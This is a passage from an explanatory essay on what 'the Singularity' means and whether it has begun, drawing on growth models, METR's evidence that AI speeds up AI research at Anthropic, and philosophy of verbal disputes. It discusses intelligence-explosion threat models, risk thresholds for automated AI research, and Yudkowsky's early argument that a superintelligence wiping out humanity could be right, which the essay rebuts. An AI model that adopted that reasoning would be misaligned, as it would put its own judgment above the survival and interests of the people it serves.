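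Several of the definitions are about growth, and different kinds of growth lead to very different places. The equation from Sandberg's survey of growth models, with X again for the stock of knowledge, is

dX/dt = g·X^φ

Divide both sides by X and the right-hand side becomes g·X^(φ−1), which is the percentage growth rate. There are three cases:

- If φ is below 1, the percentage falls as X rises. Knowledge keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential.
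- If φ is exactly 1, the percentage stays at g. Growth is exponential and no date on the curve is special.
- If φ is above 1, the percentage rises with X, and X becomes infinite at a definite date.

One can find that date by collecting everything that involves X on one side, which gives X^(−φ) dX = g dt, and integrating from the starting value X₀:

1/X^(φ−1) = 1/X₀^(φ−1) − (φ−1)·g·t

With φ above 1, the right-hand side falls by the same amount every year. The left-hand side can reach zero only if X is infinite. Both reach zero at the time

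T = 1/((φ−1)·g·X₀^(φ−1))

Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.02 a year. Growth then begins at 2 percent in all three cases, and X develops as follows:

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After ten years the three columns differ by only a percent or two, too little to detect in measurements of real technology. The doubling times differ more clearly. With φ at 1, every doubling takes about 35 years. With φ at 1.5, the first takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, each about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With φ at 0.5, doublings lengthen, from 41 years for the first to 59 for the second. So anyone who claims that growth is heading for a finite-time singularity should be able to point to a long run of doublings that keep getting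 shorter.

The infinite value in the last row marks the limit of the model and is not a forecast. Nine hours before the end of year 100, the equation puts X at about ten billion, with infinitely many doublings still to fit in. Researchers need time to run experiments, and factories need time to build chips. The equation omits these delays because they hardly matter at 2 percent growth, but at 20,000 percent they would matter more than anything else. T is therefore the latest date at which the equation could still hold. It may fail long before then, when X is 20 or a million. Until it fails, as Sandberg argued, it may describe growth quite well.

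An AI's test score may rise in a straight line while the ability it measures grows exponentially, just as the Richter scale rises by one point for each tenfold increase in shaking. The shape of a graph therefore means little until the reader knows its units.

The other mistake is to treat a single speed-up as a feedback loop. Suppose φ is 1 and a new tool raises g from 2 to 4 percent. Growth then stays at 4 percent, so progress is still exponential. If φ is 1.5, growth also rises from 2 to 4 percent over the first 50 years, but it reaches 8 percent after another 25 years and 16 percent after another 12.5. Someone who has seen growth double only once can't tell which case it is.

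### Is progress getting faster?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on top with 166 points, ahead of 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, from the rival company Anthropic. The best model of August 2025, GPT-5, had about 150. That is a gain of some 16 points in thirteen months, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch has reported for the period since 2024. On this index, then, the public frontier has moved at a brisk and fairly steady pace. (The leaders also have different strengths. Astra scores 170 on the mathematical part and only 164 on software engineering, where Fable leads with 167.)

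A steady pace in points could still be exponential progress in something more tangible, and work by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that it is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and later measurements gave a doubling time of about four months. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

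*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that METR has added much longer tasks and that the best models now manage some that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which makes it ten times as long each year.

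A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which is the middle case of the equation (φ = 1) and has no special date. The fall in doubling time from seven months to about four is some evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but it could equally reflect a switch from one exponential to a steeper one around 2024. The further drop from four months to 3.6 is weak evidence of acceleration, because METR had changed the tasks in between and the human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates.

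More importantly, benchmark tasks usually have answers that a computer can mark, and most work doesn't. Faisal reports that no model reached the human standard on tasks that call for judgment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI inside these companies can handle only much shorter pieces of real work than the charts imply. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the charts had predicted, so the gap is widening.

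Naam's data are the better guide to what AI can do in an office or a laboratory, because they come from people's actual work. But June to October is a short period for judging a trend, and Naam notes that he has hardly any data from Anthropic, where the reports of acceleration are strongest. He calls the systems impressive but disputes claims about how fast they are improving.

There is good evidence of rapid progress in AI, and moderately good evidence that it sped up around 2024. But Kurzweil's 2005 definition requires technological change so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Marcus has a point when he writes that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have gone back to hiring, and that the promised age of abundance hasn't arrived. Altman would answer that the Singularity feels like normal life to people living through it, because they get used to each wonder and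 start waiting for the next. He may be right, but if so, and if the change also looks like one smooth curve, the accelerating-change meaning gives us no way to tell when the Singularity began.

### Is AI improving AI?

The intelligence-explosion meaning is easier to test because it specifies a mechanism. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, uses this meaning when he says that the Singularity has begun. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026), he argues that AI now produces new knowledge and that people use some of that knowledge to build better AI.

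One of his examples shows how much depends on the second half of that claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI. The work needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers grows as a power of their width. Mathematicians had got the power down to about 2.37, and the new proof lowers it to 2.25. Outside mathematicians have since written up and extended the argument, so it seems to be a real discovery. But the exponent describes what happens as the tables grow without limit. The methods behind the earlier records have such enormous fixed costs that nobody uses them on tables of a practical size. A new record can be important mathematics without making any model cheaper to train. (Bauschard says openly that several of his other examples still await independent checks.)

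METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing budgets, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team looked at data on both public and unreleased models.

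*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in the Indian Express, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that more training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because compute did not grow any faster than before. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance, and Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate of the share as 80 percent. Taken literally, that would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

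This is the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up AI development, but it is still quite fragile. Lorica points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from problems with clear answers, a limitation that also troubles Naam. Much of the acceleration is also invisible from outside. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR's result was to be expected, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. This fits the steady line of Epoch's public index.

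Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it allowed more than one plausible reading. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. The argument is serious, but it also suits a company with trade secrets, and he acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

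Even if the figure of 1.9 is right, a speedup of that size could come from either a useful tool or the start of an explosion. To tell them apart, we need to know whether each year's better models will speed up research by more than the previous year's did. METR offers some evidence. It judged that AI's contribution had grown over time, and it found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Unfortunately, as Zvi notes, Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

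Another finding suggests that there are bottlenecks. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Yet the company's models improved less than twice as fast as before. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, or AI may speed up only part of the work that progress depends on. If AI did half of the work twelve times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the whole would go only twice as fast. A loop in which AI speeds up AI development keeps accelerating only if AI also takes over the work that now slows it down.

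People still do much of that work, whereas in Good's argument the machine is the designer. In the autumn of 2026, human researchers at Anthropic remained in control and mostly used the models as very fast research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarized one of METR's conclusions as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

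*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and build more chip factories. A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion adds the second, and a full-stack explosion involves all three. Software can change in days while a chip factory takes years to build, so a software explosion could be by far the fastest, but it would have to keep going on a roughly fixed stock of computers. A full-stack explosion would start more slowly and could go much further.

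METR's evidence concerns the software loop, since the pace changed while the growth of training compute did not. Altman's essay touches on all three loops. He imagines AI that finds better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware, and robots that dig up the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots and chips. He presents the robots as a future development.

Anthropic has a safety policy with thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judges it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read the full assessment and thought Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report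 on where the company stands.

The evidence has become considerably stronger in half a year. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered much the same question and concluded that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it. Evidence from METR has since made that explanation less likely. AI now seems to speed up AI research, at least in one company. There is still no good evidence that each round of improvement is larger than the last, which Good's intelligence explosion requires.

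### Does a superintelligence exist?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs step by step, certified the proof the next day. The Lean version is about 17 million lines long. The institute that offers a million dollars for a solution has not decided whether to pay.

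Musk was reacting to this news in his November post. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, drew a similar conclusion at greater length. The Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his argument that no other intellectual feat compares with this one, so AI has now done something harder than the work in nearly every major human field. In his view, AI may have lacked context and know-how in other fields, but raw intelligence was not the obstacle. He expects AI to automate its own improvement soon.

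It is doubtful that a system able to solve the hardest problem in one field could do so in every field, because problems are hard in different ways. Mathematics is unusual in that a system trying to prove a theorem can check whether it has succeeded without asking anybody, so it can fail a million times with little harm. A system trying to run a hospital or choose a research programme can't check its success this way, or can only do so years later. Claude also had human help in this case. By Alpöge's account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

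Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that AI still fails at much easier things. In a reply to Musk quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that no car can yet drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in twenty hours and Musk has billions of hours of training data. One reader answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying customers. A defender of Musk could also say that driving is hardly a field of thought, and that an AI could be superintelligent without being able to do physical tasks.

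That defence doesn't cover judgment, which counts as thought by any standard and in which people still do better than AI on METR's tests. Marcus has a broader list of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, made before the Riemann proof, AI systems could do at most two. Even a generous recount would leave AI well short of exceeding people in virtually all fields, and Good's definition is stricter than that.

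### Can anyone still see ahead?

If Altman was right that we passed the event horizon by June 2025, and meant it in Vinge's sense, forecasts made since then should have been worthless. Some have turned out quite well, including Altman's own guess that 2026 would bring systems with novel insights, which looks correct. Others missed moderately. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate. Naam thinks people who extrapolated the benchmark charts guessed too high. These are ordinary errors that forecasters can still learn from.

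Forecasts of what comes next are much further apart. Zvi says that a naive extrapolation puts fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October that superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months off. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Marcus thinks superintelligence will probably not arrive this decade, and doubts that our descendants will ever call a single moment the Singularity. Kurzweil still predicts the Singularity for 2045. The forecasts differ partly because they predict different things and partly because nobody knows. People have often been unable to predict the future, so this uncertainty alone does not show that we have reached Vinge's horizon. He expected a horizon because minds greater than ours would be shaping events, and on the evidence so far, they are not yet doing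 so.

The Riemann proof offers a small preview of his situation. The Fields medalist James Maynard said that no human fully understands it yet. Mathematicians can still be confident that it is correct, because a far simpler program has checked every line. They are like the weak chess player who can't follow the machine's moves but can see who won. They can rely on the check because everyone agreed in advance on what counts as a proof.

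Whether the Singularity has begun is easiest to settle under Kurzweil's 2024 definition, in which people merge with AI. By that definition it has not begun, because nobody has extended their brain with virtual neurons in the cloud. Marcus expects that to take many decades, or even centuries. The table compares this definition with the others, using evidence as of the beginning of December 2026.

| Meaning | What would show it | How the evidence stands |
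|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology improves faster and faster and transforms human life | Faster progress on AI benchmarks since about 2024; no comparable transformation of daily life |
| Finite-time singularity | A long run of doublings, each shorter than the last | No such run; most measures fit an exponential, or two in succession |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools shorten the time to the next ones | Supported at Anthropic, where estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9 times |
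| Intelligence explosion | AI designs better AI, and each round speeds up the next | One speed-up, with people still in control; no evidence yet of a growing series |
| Superintelligence | A mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually all fields of thought | Extraordinary results in mathematics; still below people in work that needs judgment |
| Event horizon | Present knowledge no longer supports any forecast | Not reached; forecasts disagree widely, but some recent ones were roughly right |
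| Merger with AI | People think partly with artificial extensions of their brains | Not reached |

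## Is the disagreement only about a word, and should the word be dropped?

Someone who says the Singularity has begun and someone who says it hasn't may agree about everything that is happening in the world. If one means accelerating change and the other means superintelligence, both could be right. Some arguments about the Singularity, but not all, are only about the word, and there is a fairly simple way to tell which.

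### Chalmers's test

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when two people disagree about a sentence only because they disagree about what some expression in it means. He takes his first example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel scurries around the trunk, always keeping it between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because he is always in front. Everybody agrees on where the man and the squirrel were, so there is nothing else to find out.

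For less obvious cases Chalmers offers a test, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Ask both sides to state, without it, something that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. (Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it would lead reasonable people to agree about the original sentence.)
3. If they can, they should argue about that instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

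When people argue over a question such as "What is freedom?", David Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones, freedom₁ and freedom₂, one for each side's definition, and then asking whether the two sides disagree about either of them. Many disputes turn out to be partly verbal, and a real disagreement remains after the word is replaced.

The test can fail for a very basic word such as "good", because there may be no other words for stating a moral disagreement. "Singularity" isn't that basic, since I. J. Good argued for an intelligence explosion without using the word.

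Chalmers thinks verbal disputes can matter. Whether people call an act "torture" can greatly affect how they respond to it, even if they agree on what happened. Similarly, when the head of an AI company announces that the Singularity has begun, investors and lawmakers may react to the word's associations, whatever he meant by it. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns philosophers that calling a careful debate merely verbal amounts to accusing the people in it of arguing about nothing, so the accuser bears a heavy burden of proof. It is therefore better to check whether each exchange is merely verbal than to dismiss the whole subject.

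### Kurzweil's date and Vinge's

In *What Is the Singularity?* (2014), the economist Ted Chu notes that Kurzweil predicts the Singularity around 2045 and Vinge predicts it before 2030. The two appear to disagree by at least fifteen years.

Without the word "Singularity", the disagreement between Vinge and Kurzweil about dates disappears, because they were predicting different events. Vinge was predicting the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil, in 2005, was predicting a period of extremely fast and deep change, which he dated by the year in which new computers would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains. Vinge gave no date for computers reaching that level. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has long expected AI to be able to match every human ability in 2029. No single person can do that, and a machine that could do it at a computer's speed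 would be at least what Vinge called weakly superhuman. Kurzweil's date for Vinge's event therefore falls within the range Vinge gave.

Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between 2029 and 2045. Somebody who expects the first superhuman mind to transform the world within weeks would have a real disagreement with him, because they would think this far too long. But Vinge did not commit himself to that view. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he listed Kurzweil's new book as an example of a soft takeoff, the slow kind, and added that people may argue about when such a transition began and ended.

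### Whether self-improvement feeds on itself

A different exchange survives the test, which its two participants more or less ran on themselves. In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the journalist George Dvorsky defends the idea against Ramez Naam, who thinks that superhuman machines are possible but much further away than enthusiasts believe. Naam starts with the word, saying that in mathematics a singularity is what you get by dividing by zero, and that being twice as smart as a human doesn't mean you can make yourself infinitely smart. Dvorsky replies that nobody is claiming infinity, only a rise to a very high level in a fairly short time. That settles the verbal part of the dispute, and Dvorsky then agrees that people should retire the word.

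People still disagree when the word is dropped. The remaining question is roughly whether a machine that improves its own design makes the next improvement easier to find, or whether improvements get harder faster than the machine gets better.

Naam thinks natural obstacles generally prevent fast takeoffs. For many interesting problems, exponentially more computing power produces only steady progress. If each item added to a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. He also cites drug development, where progress has slowed exponentially (a trend called "Eroom's law", Moore's law backwards). Corporations, which he considers a sort of superhuman intelligence, already work to increase their own abilities without causing an intelligence explosion.

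Dvorsky says he is undecided about speed, but suggests that huge numbers of processors working in parallel could make up for any lack of power. They couldn't for the kind of problem Naam has in mind, because a thousand processors would also let a machine handle only about ten more items at best. Naam's argument has a gap too, because an engineer rarely needs the best possible answer, and a good approximation often takes far less computation to find. The difficulty of solving the problem exactly may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a machine could improve its successors.

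Neither man can win this argument by redefining a word. If they suspected that "smart" was also causing confusion, Chalmers would have them ban it too and ask a more concrete question whose answer doesn't depend on terminology. For example, if AI systems take over the work of making AI cheaper to train, will each halving of the cost take less time than the one before?

### Is it like "democracy"?

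"Singularity" may be the same kind of term as "democracy". People have argued for centuries about what democracy is, and few of them would accept that they were only arguing about a word. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain how such arguments can be endless and still reasonable.

He imagines a championship in a game a bit like skittles, with no points and no judges. The team that plays best is the champion. One team has perfected speed, another direction, another swerve or spin, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. They all understand the word "champions", but they disagree about what makes for good play, and no general rule can settle that disagreement.

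According to Gallie, a concept is essentially contested only if it refers to a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and it must be open to change, as circumstances change, in ways nobody can prescribe in advance. Each side must also know that others use the term differently, and defend its own use against theirs. Plain confusion could still meet these conditions, so Gallie adds two more. All sides must trace their use back to an original exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. He thinks that "a Christian life" fits best, and that art and democracy fit well enough. Those who argue about democracy share a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many of them claim to draw on the French Revolution.

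"Singularity" meets some of these conditions. Its users rank the parts of the idea differently. Vinge put superhuman minds first, while Kurzweil, at least in 2005, emphasized the pace of change. Users also know that rival definitions exist. Wood, writing for Transpolitica, gives his own definition and then four he considers incomplete.

But most of them are not praising anything. Kurzweil called the period neither utopian nor dystopian. Wood says some people use the word as if a glorious outcome were guaranteed, but he thinks any serious discussion must allow for negative Singularities as well as positive ones. Chu complains that the concept is "neutral" and technological, and very hard to give any value: "We need a weapon, but a flag is more important."

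Gallie argues in a footnote that if two descriptions fit the same facts equally well, it would normally be absurd to insist on one of them. Insisting makes sense when the term confers praise, because one description may then be better than the other for moral or aesthetic persuasion. Without the praise, people have little reason to argue over the proper use of "Singularity" when they could use two words.

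The Singularity also lacks an exemplar. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) defends Gallie's theory and treats the exemplar as the key to it. People can look back on the French Revolution, but there is no past event that everybody accepts as a Singularity. The nearest thing is a handful of texts, such as Ulam's obituary of von Neumann and Vinge's essays. These describe a possible event that hasn't happened yet, so it has no achievement for anyone to carry on.

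Gallie contrasts his contested concepts with a confusing term that covers "two or more concepts which only needed to be discriminated". "Singularity" seems to be a term of this kind, but "successful Singularity" is not, because "successful" does confer praise. Suppose one person defines success as human survival and another as continued human control. Even if they call these success₁ and success₂ and agree on exactly which futures would contain each, they will still disagree about which to aim for.

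### The case against the word

If the word only hides several ideas, people could stop using it. Sandberg reports that some critics want to avoid it altogether. He does not call for that himself, but he says the word has at least led many people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the idea as unphysical. That is a real drawback, because few, if any, of the idea's defenders expect infinite progress.

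The programmer and blogger Tim Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, calls the terminology ridiculous because the word has several contradictory meanings and nobody had used such a term for historical events before. He is right about the meanings but not quite right about the precedent. In an 1873 essay that Wood quotes, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", tiny influences that can have enormous results, and his examples included a little word that starts a war. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, on the same website as Tyler's piece, makes the more technical objection that progress has been exponential and exponential curves have no singular point. This is correct and counts against using the word for accelerating change, but it doesn't apply to Vinge's use, in which the break came from a new kind of mind.

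Yudkowsky gave up on the word too. He wrote that it had a much narrower meaning when he helped start the Singularity Institute, and had since picked up all sorts of unsavoury connotations. The kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, so he told his readers to forget the word and consider the possibility that technology could soon produce minds smarter than ours. The Institute also dropped the word from its name.

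Others in the field did much the same. AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to the risks of AI, says that people have used the term inconsistently and that researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, no longer use it much. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers write, lists several meanings and says that the forum focuses broadly on the intelligence explosion. "Intelligence explosion" is already a clear name for what this community mostly means, so it gains little from also using "singularity", which has other meanings.

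The philosopher Max More separates accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, and asks whether people could keep the first while avoiding the other two. This is one of the more practical questions in the subject, but anybody who uses "the Singularity" to mean all three as one event will not think to ask it.

### Prophecy

Naam's other complaint is that the word has a quasi-religious aura. He says people offer it as the answer to everything, including worries about health, climate change and poverty. Erik Sofge had gone further in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, which calls the Singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative" and prompted Dvorsky to contact Naam. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* mocks it as a Rapture for nerds, referring to the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven at the end of days.

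The Singularity resembles the Second Coming in that the world as we know it ends soon, and those alive at the right time may escape death. Vinge even allowed for a future under "benevolent gods". But the resemblance helps explain why people like the idea more than it bears on whether the idea is true. It doesn't show that any premise of Good's argument is false, which is what a critic would need to show.

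A more useful way to test the comparison with prophecy is to look at how forecasters treat their dates. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a reposted copy of his 1993 essay, Vinge mentions Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. He gives this as his reason for naming a definite range of years, which allowed readers to check whether he was wrong. Kurzweil is more open to the charge. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he presents his law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, and he has kept the date of 2045 while changing what is supposed to happen then. If a forecaster keeps the date but changes the event, it becomes hard to say what would count as a failure. The comparison with prophecy is fair for Kurzweil's forecast, but it doesn't apply to everyone who uses the word.

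Dropping the word would probably help a little with the loose thinking that Naam describes. People may accept "the Singularity will solve climate change" as an explanation, but they are more likely to ask how and why if they are told that "a superintelligent AI will solve climate change."

### The case for keeping it

Wood is aware of the confusion but keeps the word. He thinks the Singularity could be the most important concept in human history, and his remedy is to define the word carefully before using it. He has been willing to play down other terms. When his Transpolitica site launched a new project, the word "transhumanist" had moved into the background because, according to the announcement, it provoked so many hostile reactions.

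Chu has mixed feelings about the word "Singularity" but is glad that such a catchy term has made people aware of a time when humans may no longer be the most intelligent beings in the world. That is a decent argument for using the word to attract attention, but it doesn't show that the word gives people the right idea.

The best argument for keeping the word "singularity" is that no other term, including the usual substitutes, covers the same range of meanings.

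| Term | What it refers to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | A process in which intelligent systems design more intelligent ones, which do the same again | Fast progress with other causes; a superhuman mind that cannot improve on itself |
| Takeoff | The transition to superintelligence, and especially how long it takes | What drives the transition; what the world is like afterwards |
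| Superintelligence | A mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually all fields of thought | How and when it arises; whether it changes anything |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Enhanced human brains; whether the AI is more intelligent than people |

None of the four includes the idea that the future is unpredictable. A century in which human researchers alone kept doubling the pace of progress would be a Singularity by Kurzweil's 2005 definition but would contain none of the four.

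So a word that covers the whole family of definitions has some use, for example in a book title or a history of the idea. But its breadth makes it a poor word for predictions. Listeners know roughly what to look for if someone predicts transformative AI by 2040, but they would need a definition to understand a prediction of the Singularity by 2040. The forecaster could give that definition without using the word.

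AISafety.info says that people have also used the substitute terms with overlapping and sometimes changing meanings. For example, the word "slow" on its own gives nearly the opposite impression of the "slow takeoff" that the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts. He expects it to result in hyperbolic growth, which has a finite-time singularity, so his slow takeoff becomes very fast in the end. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

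A "hard takeoff", the sudden kind, doesn't require an AI to improve itself, though the term leads many people to assume it does. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce large enough leaps for a hard takeoff before self-improvement gets going. Dvorsky himself suggested the terms "Machine Intelligence Explosion", which is clear enough, and "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies", which has not caught on.

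### The word since 2025

The most prominent people in the industry are using the word again, including Altman and Musk in their announcements, and critics such as Marcus use it in their replies. The word is clearly no longer confined to futurists, but we would need to count its use in many more texts to know how common it has become.

Researchers who try to measure what "singularity" describes seem to prefer narrower terms, with good reason, since each term makes clear what kind of evidence would count. METR wrote about the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic, and researchers at Forethought distinguished three types of intelligence explosion.

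The executives sometimes use the narrower terms alongside "singularity". In November 2026, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. LeCun promptly disputed the claim about superintelligence, but it is hard to say what further claim Musk would have had to defend for mentioning the singularity.

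## What have people meant by a "successful" Singularity?

In 1993 Vinge asked whether people could avoid the Singularity and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive it. He used the word for the event, whatever its outcome. By the end of the decade, a small group who called themselves Singularitarians wanted to bring the event about. They began to use "Singularity" for their goal also, so they had to decide what would count as reaching it.

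### A mind with enough power

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described how a new nonprofit, volunteer programmers and an AI industry might produce a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. He gives two definitions of the Singularity. "The old definition" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The second, the goal of Singularitarians, is the existence of at least one transhuman (a mind beyond the human level) with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. He defines failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System, because a Singularity could then never happen. He adds that most of his readers would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so billions of deaths would probably be at least a partial failure.

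He set this low standard on purpose. He thought that nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that can build almost anything and copy themselves, would probably arrive by about 2010 at the rate of progress at the time, and AI only around 2020. He expected a war fought with nanotechnological weapons to follow, which might kill everyone. So he wanted AI to come first, and he did not think "we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity we get.

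He also explained how to choose between plans. You give each possible future a value, estimate how probable each action makes it, multiply the two and add up the results. In his example, one action leads to a 50 percent chance of the Singularity and a 30 percent chance of nanotechnological war. Another leads to a 45 percent chance of the Singularity and a 20 percent chance of war. He doesn't say which is better. If the Singularity is worth s, the war −n, and every other future zero, the first action is worth 0.5s − 0.3n and the second 0.45s − 0.2n, so the first is better only if s is more than twice n.

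But this gives all Singularities the same value. Suppose that half of them are as bad as the war, and the other half are as good as the war is bad. Then s is zero on average, and the only reason to make a Singularity more likely is to prevent the war. Yudkowsky did consider whether minds that started out human would be nicer than minds that started out as AIs, but he doubted it. Even if it were true, he thought, the people working towards one kind of Singularity should not sabotage the other, because fighting among themselves would make the war more likely.

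He hoped for more than his definition requires. In his preferred scenario, the AI invents nanotechnology, probably within days, and quietly spreads tiny guardians around the world that can disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Nobody dies any more, where previously about 150,000 people had died every day. But the goal as he defined it would still be reached if a transhuman had enough power to do all this and did not use it.

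Yudkowsky was relaxed about this because of an argument he had made in 1997, which he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It went roughly like this:

1. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good and it doesn't matter what we do. We can therefore ignore that possibility when we decide.
2. If life has a meaning, people have failed to discover it, and the problem is probably too hard for them. They need a superintelligence to solve it.
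3. Someone may object that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. But then either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or nothing is right and the objection has no force.
4. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

The third step leaves out the most important case, in which the superintelligence wipes out humanity and is wrong to do so. A mind can be very good at getting what it wants and still want something terrible. Yudkowsky says he missed this because he imagined "should" as a force that would bind any mind that worked it out, and assumed without noticing that this was what people mean by "right".

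### Friendly AI

He first moved away from this view in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). "Friendly AI" is his term for AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the time it can make real-world plans, no matter how advanced it later becomes. The last condition rules out designs that work only while the AI is fairly stupid or believes something false, because they will fail in the long run.

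This makes benevolence part of the goal but doesn't specify what benevolence would involve. Yudkowsky writes that if you ask twenty futurists, you get twenty answers. The answers differ partly because futurists imagine the AI in different jobs. One pictures a system that runs a city's traffic, and another pictures a superintelligence that manages all the matter in a solar system. Yudkowsky therefore makes the standard depend on the job, so that a perfectly Friendly AI does whatever is perfectly Friendly for the job it has.

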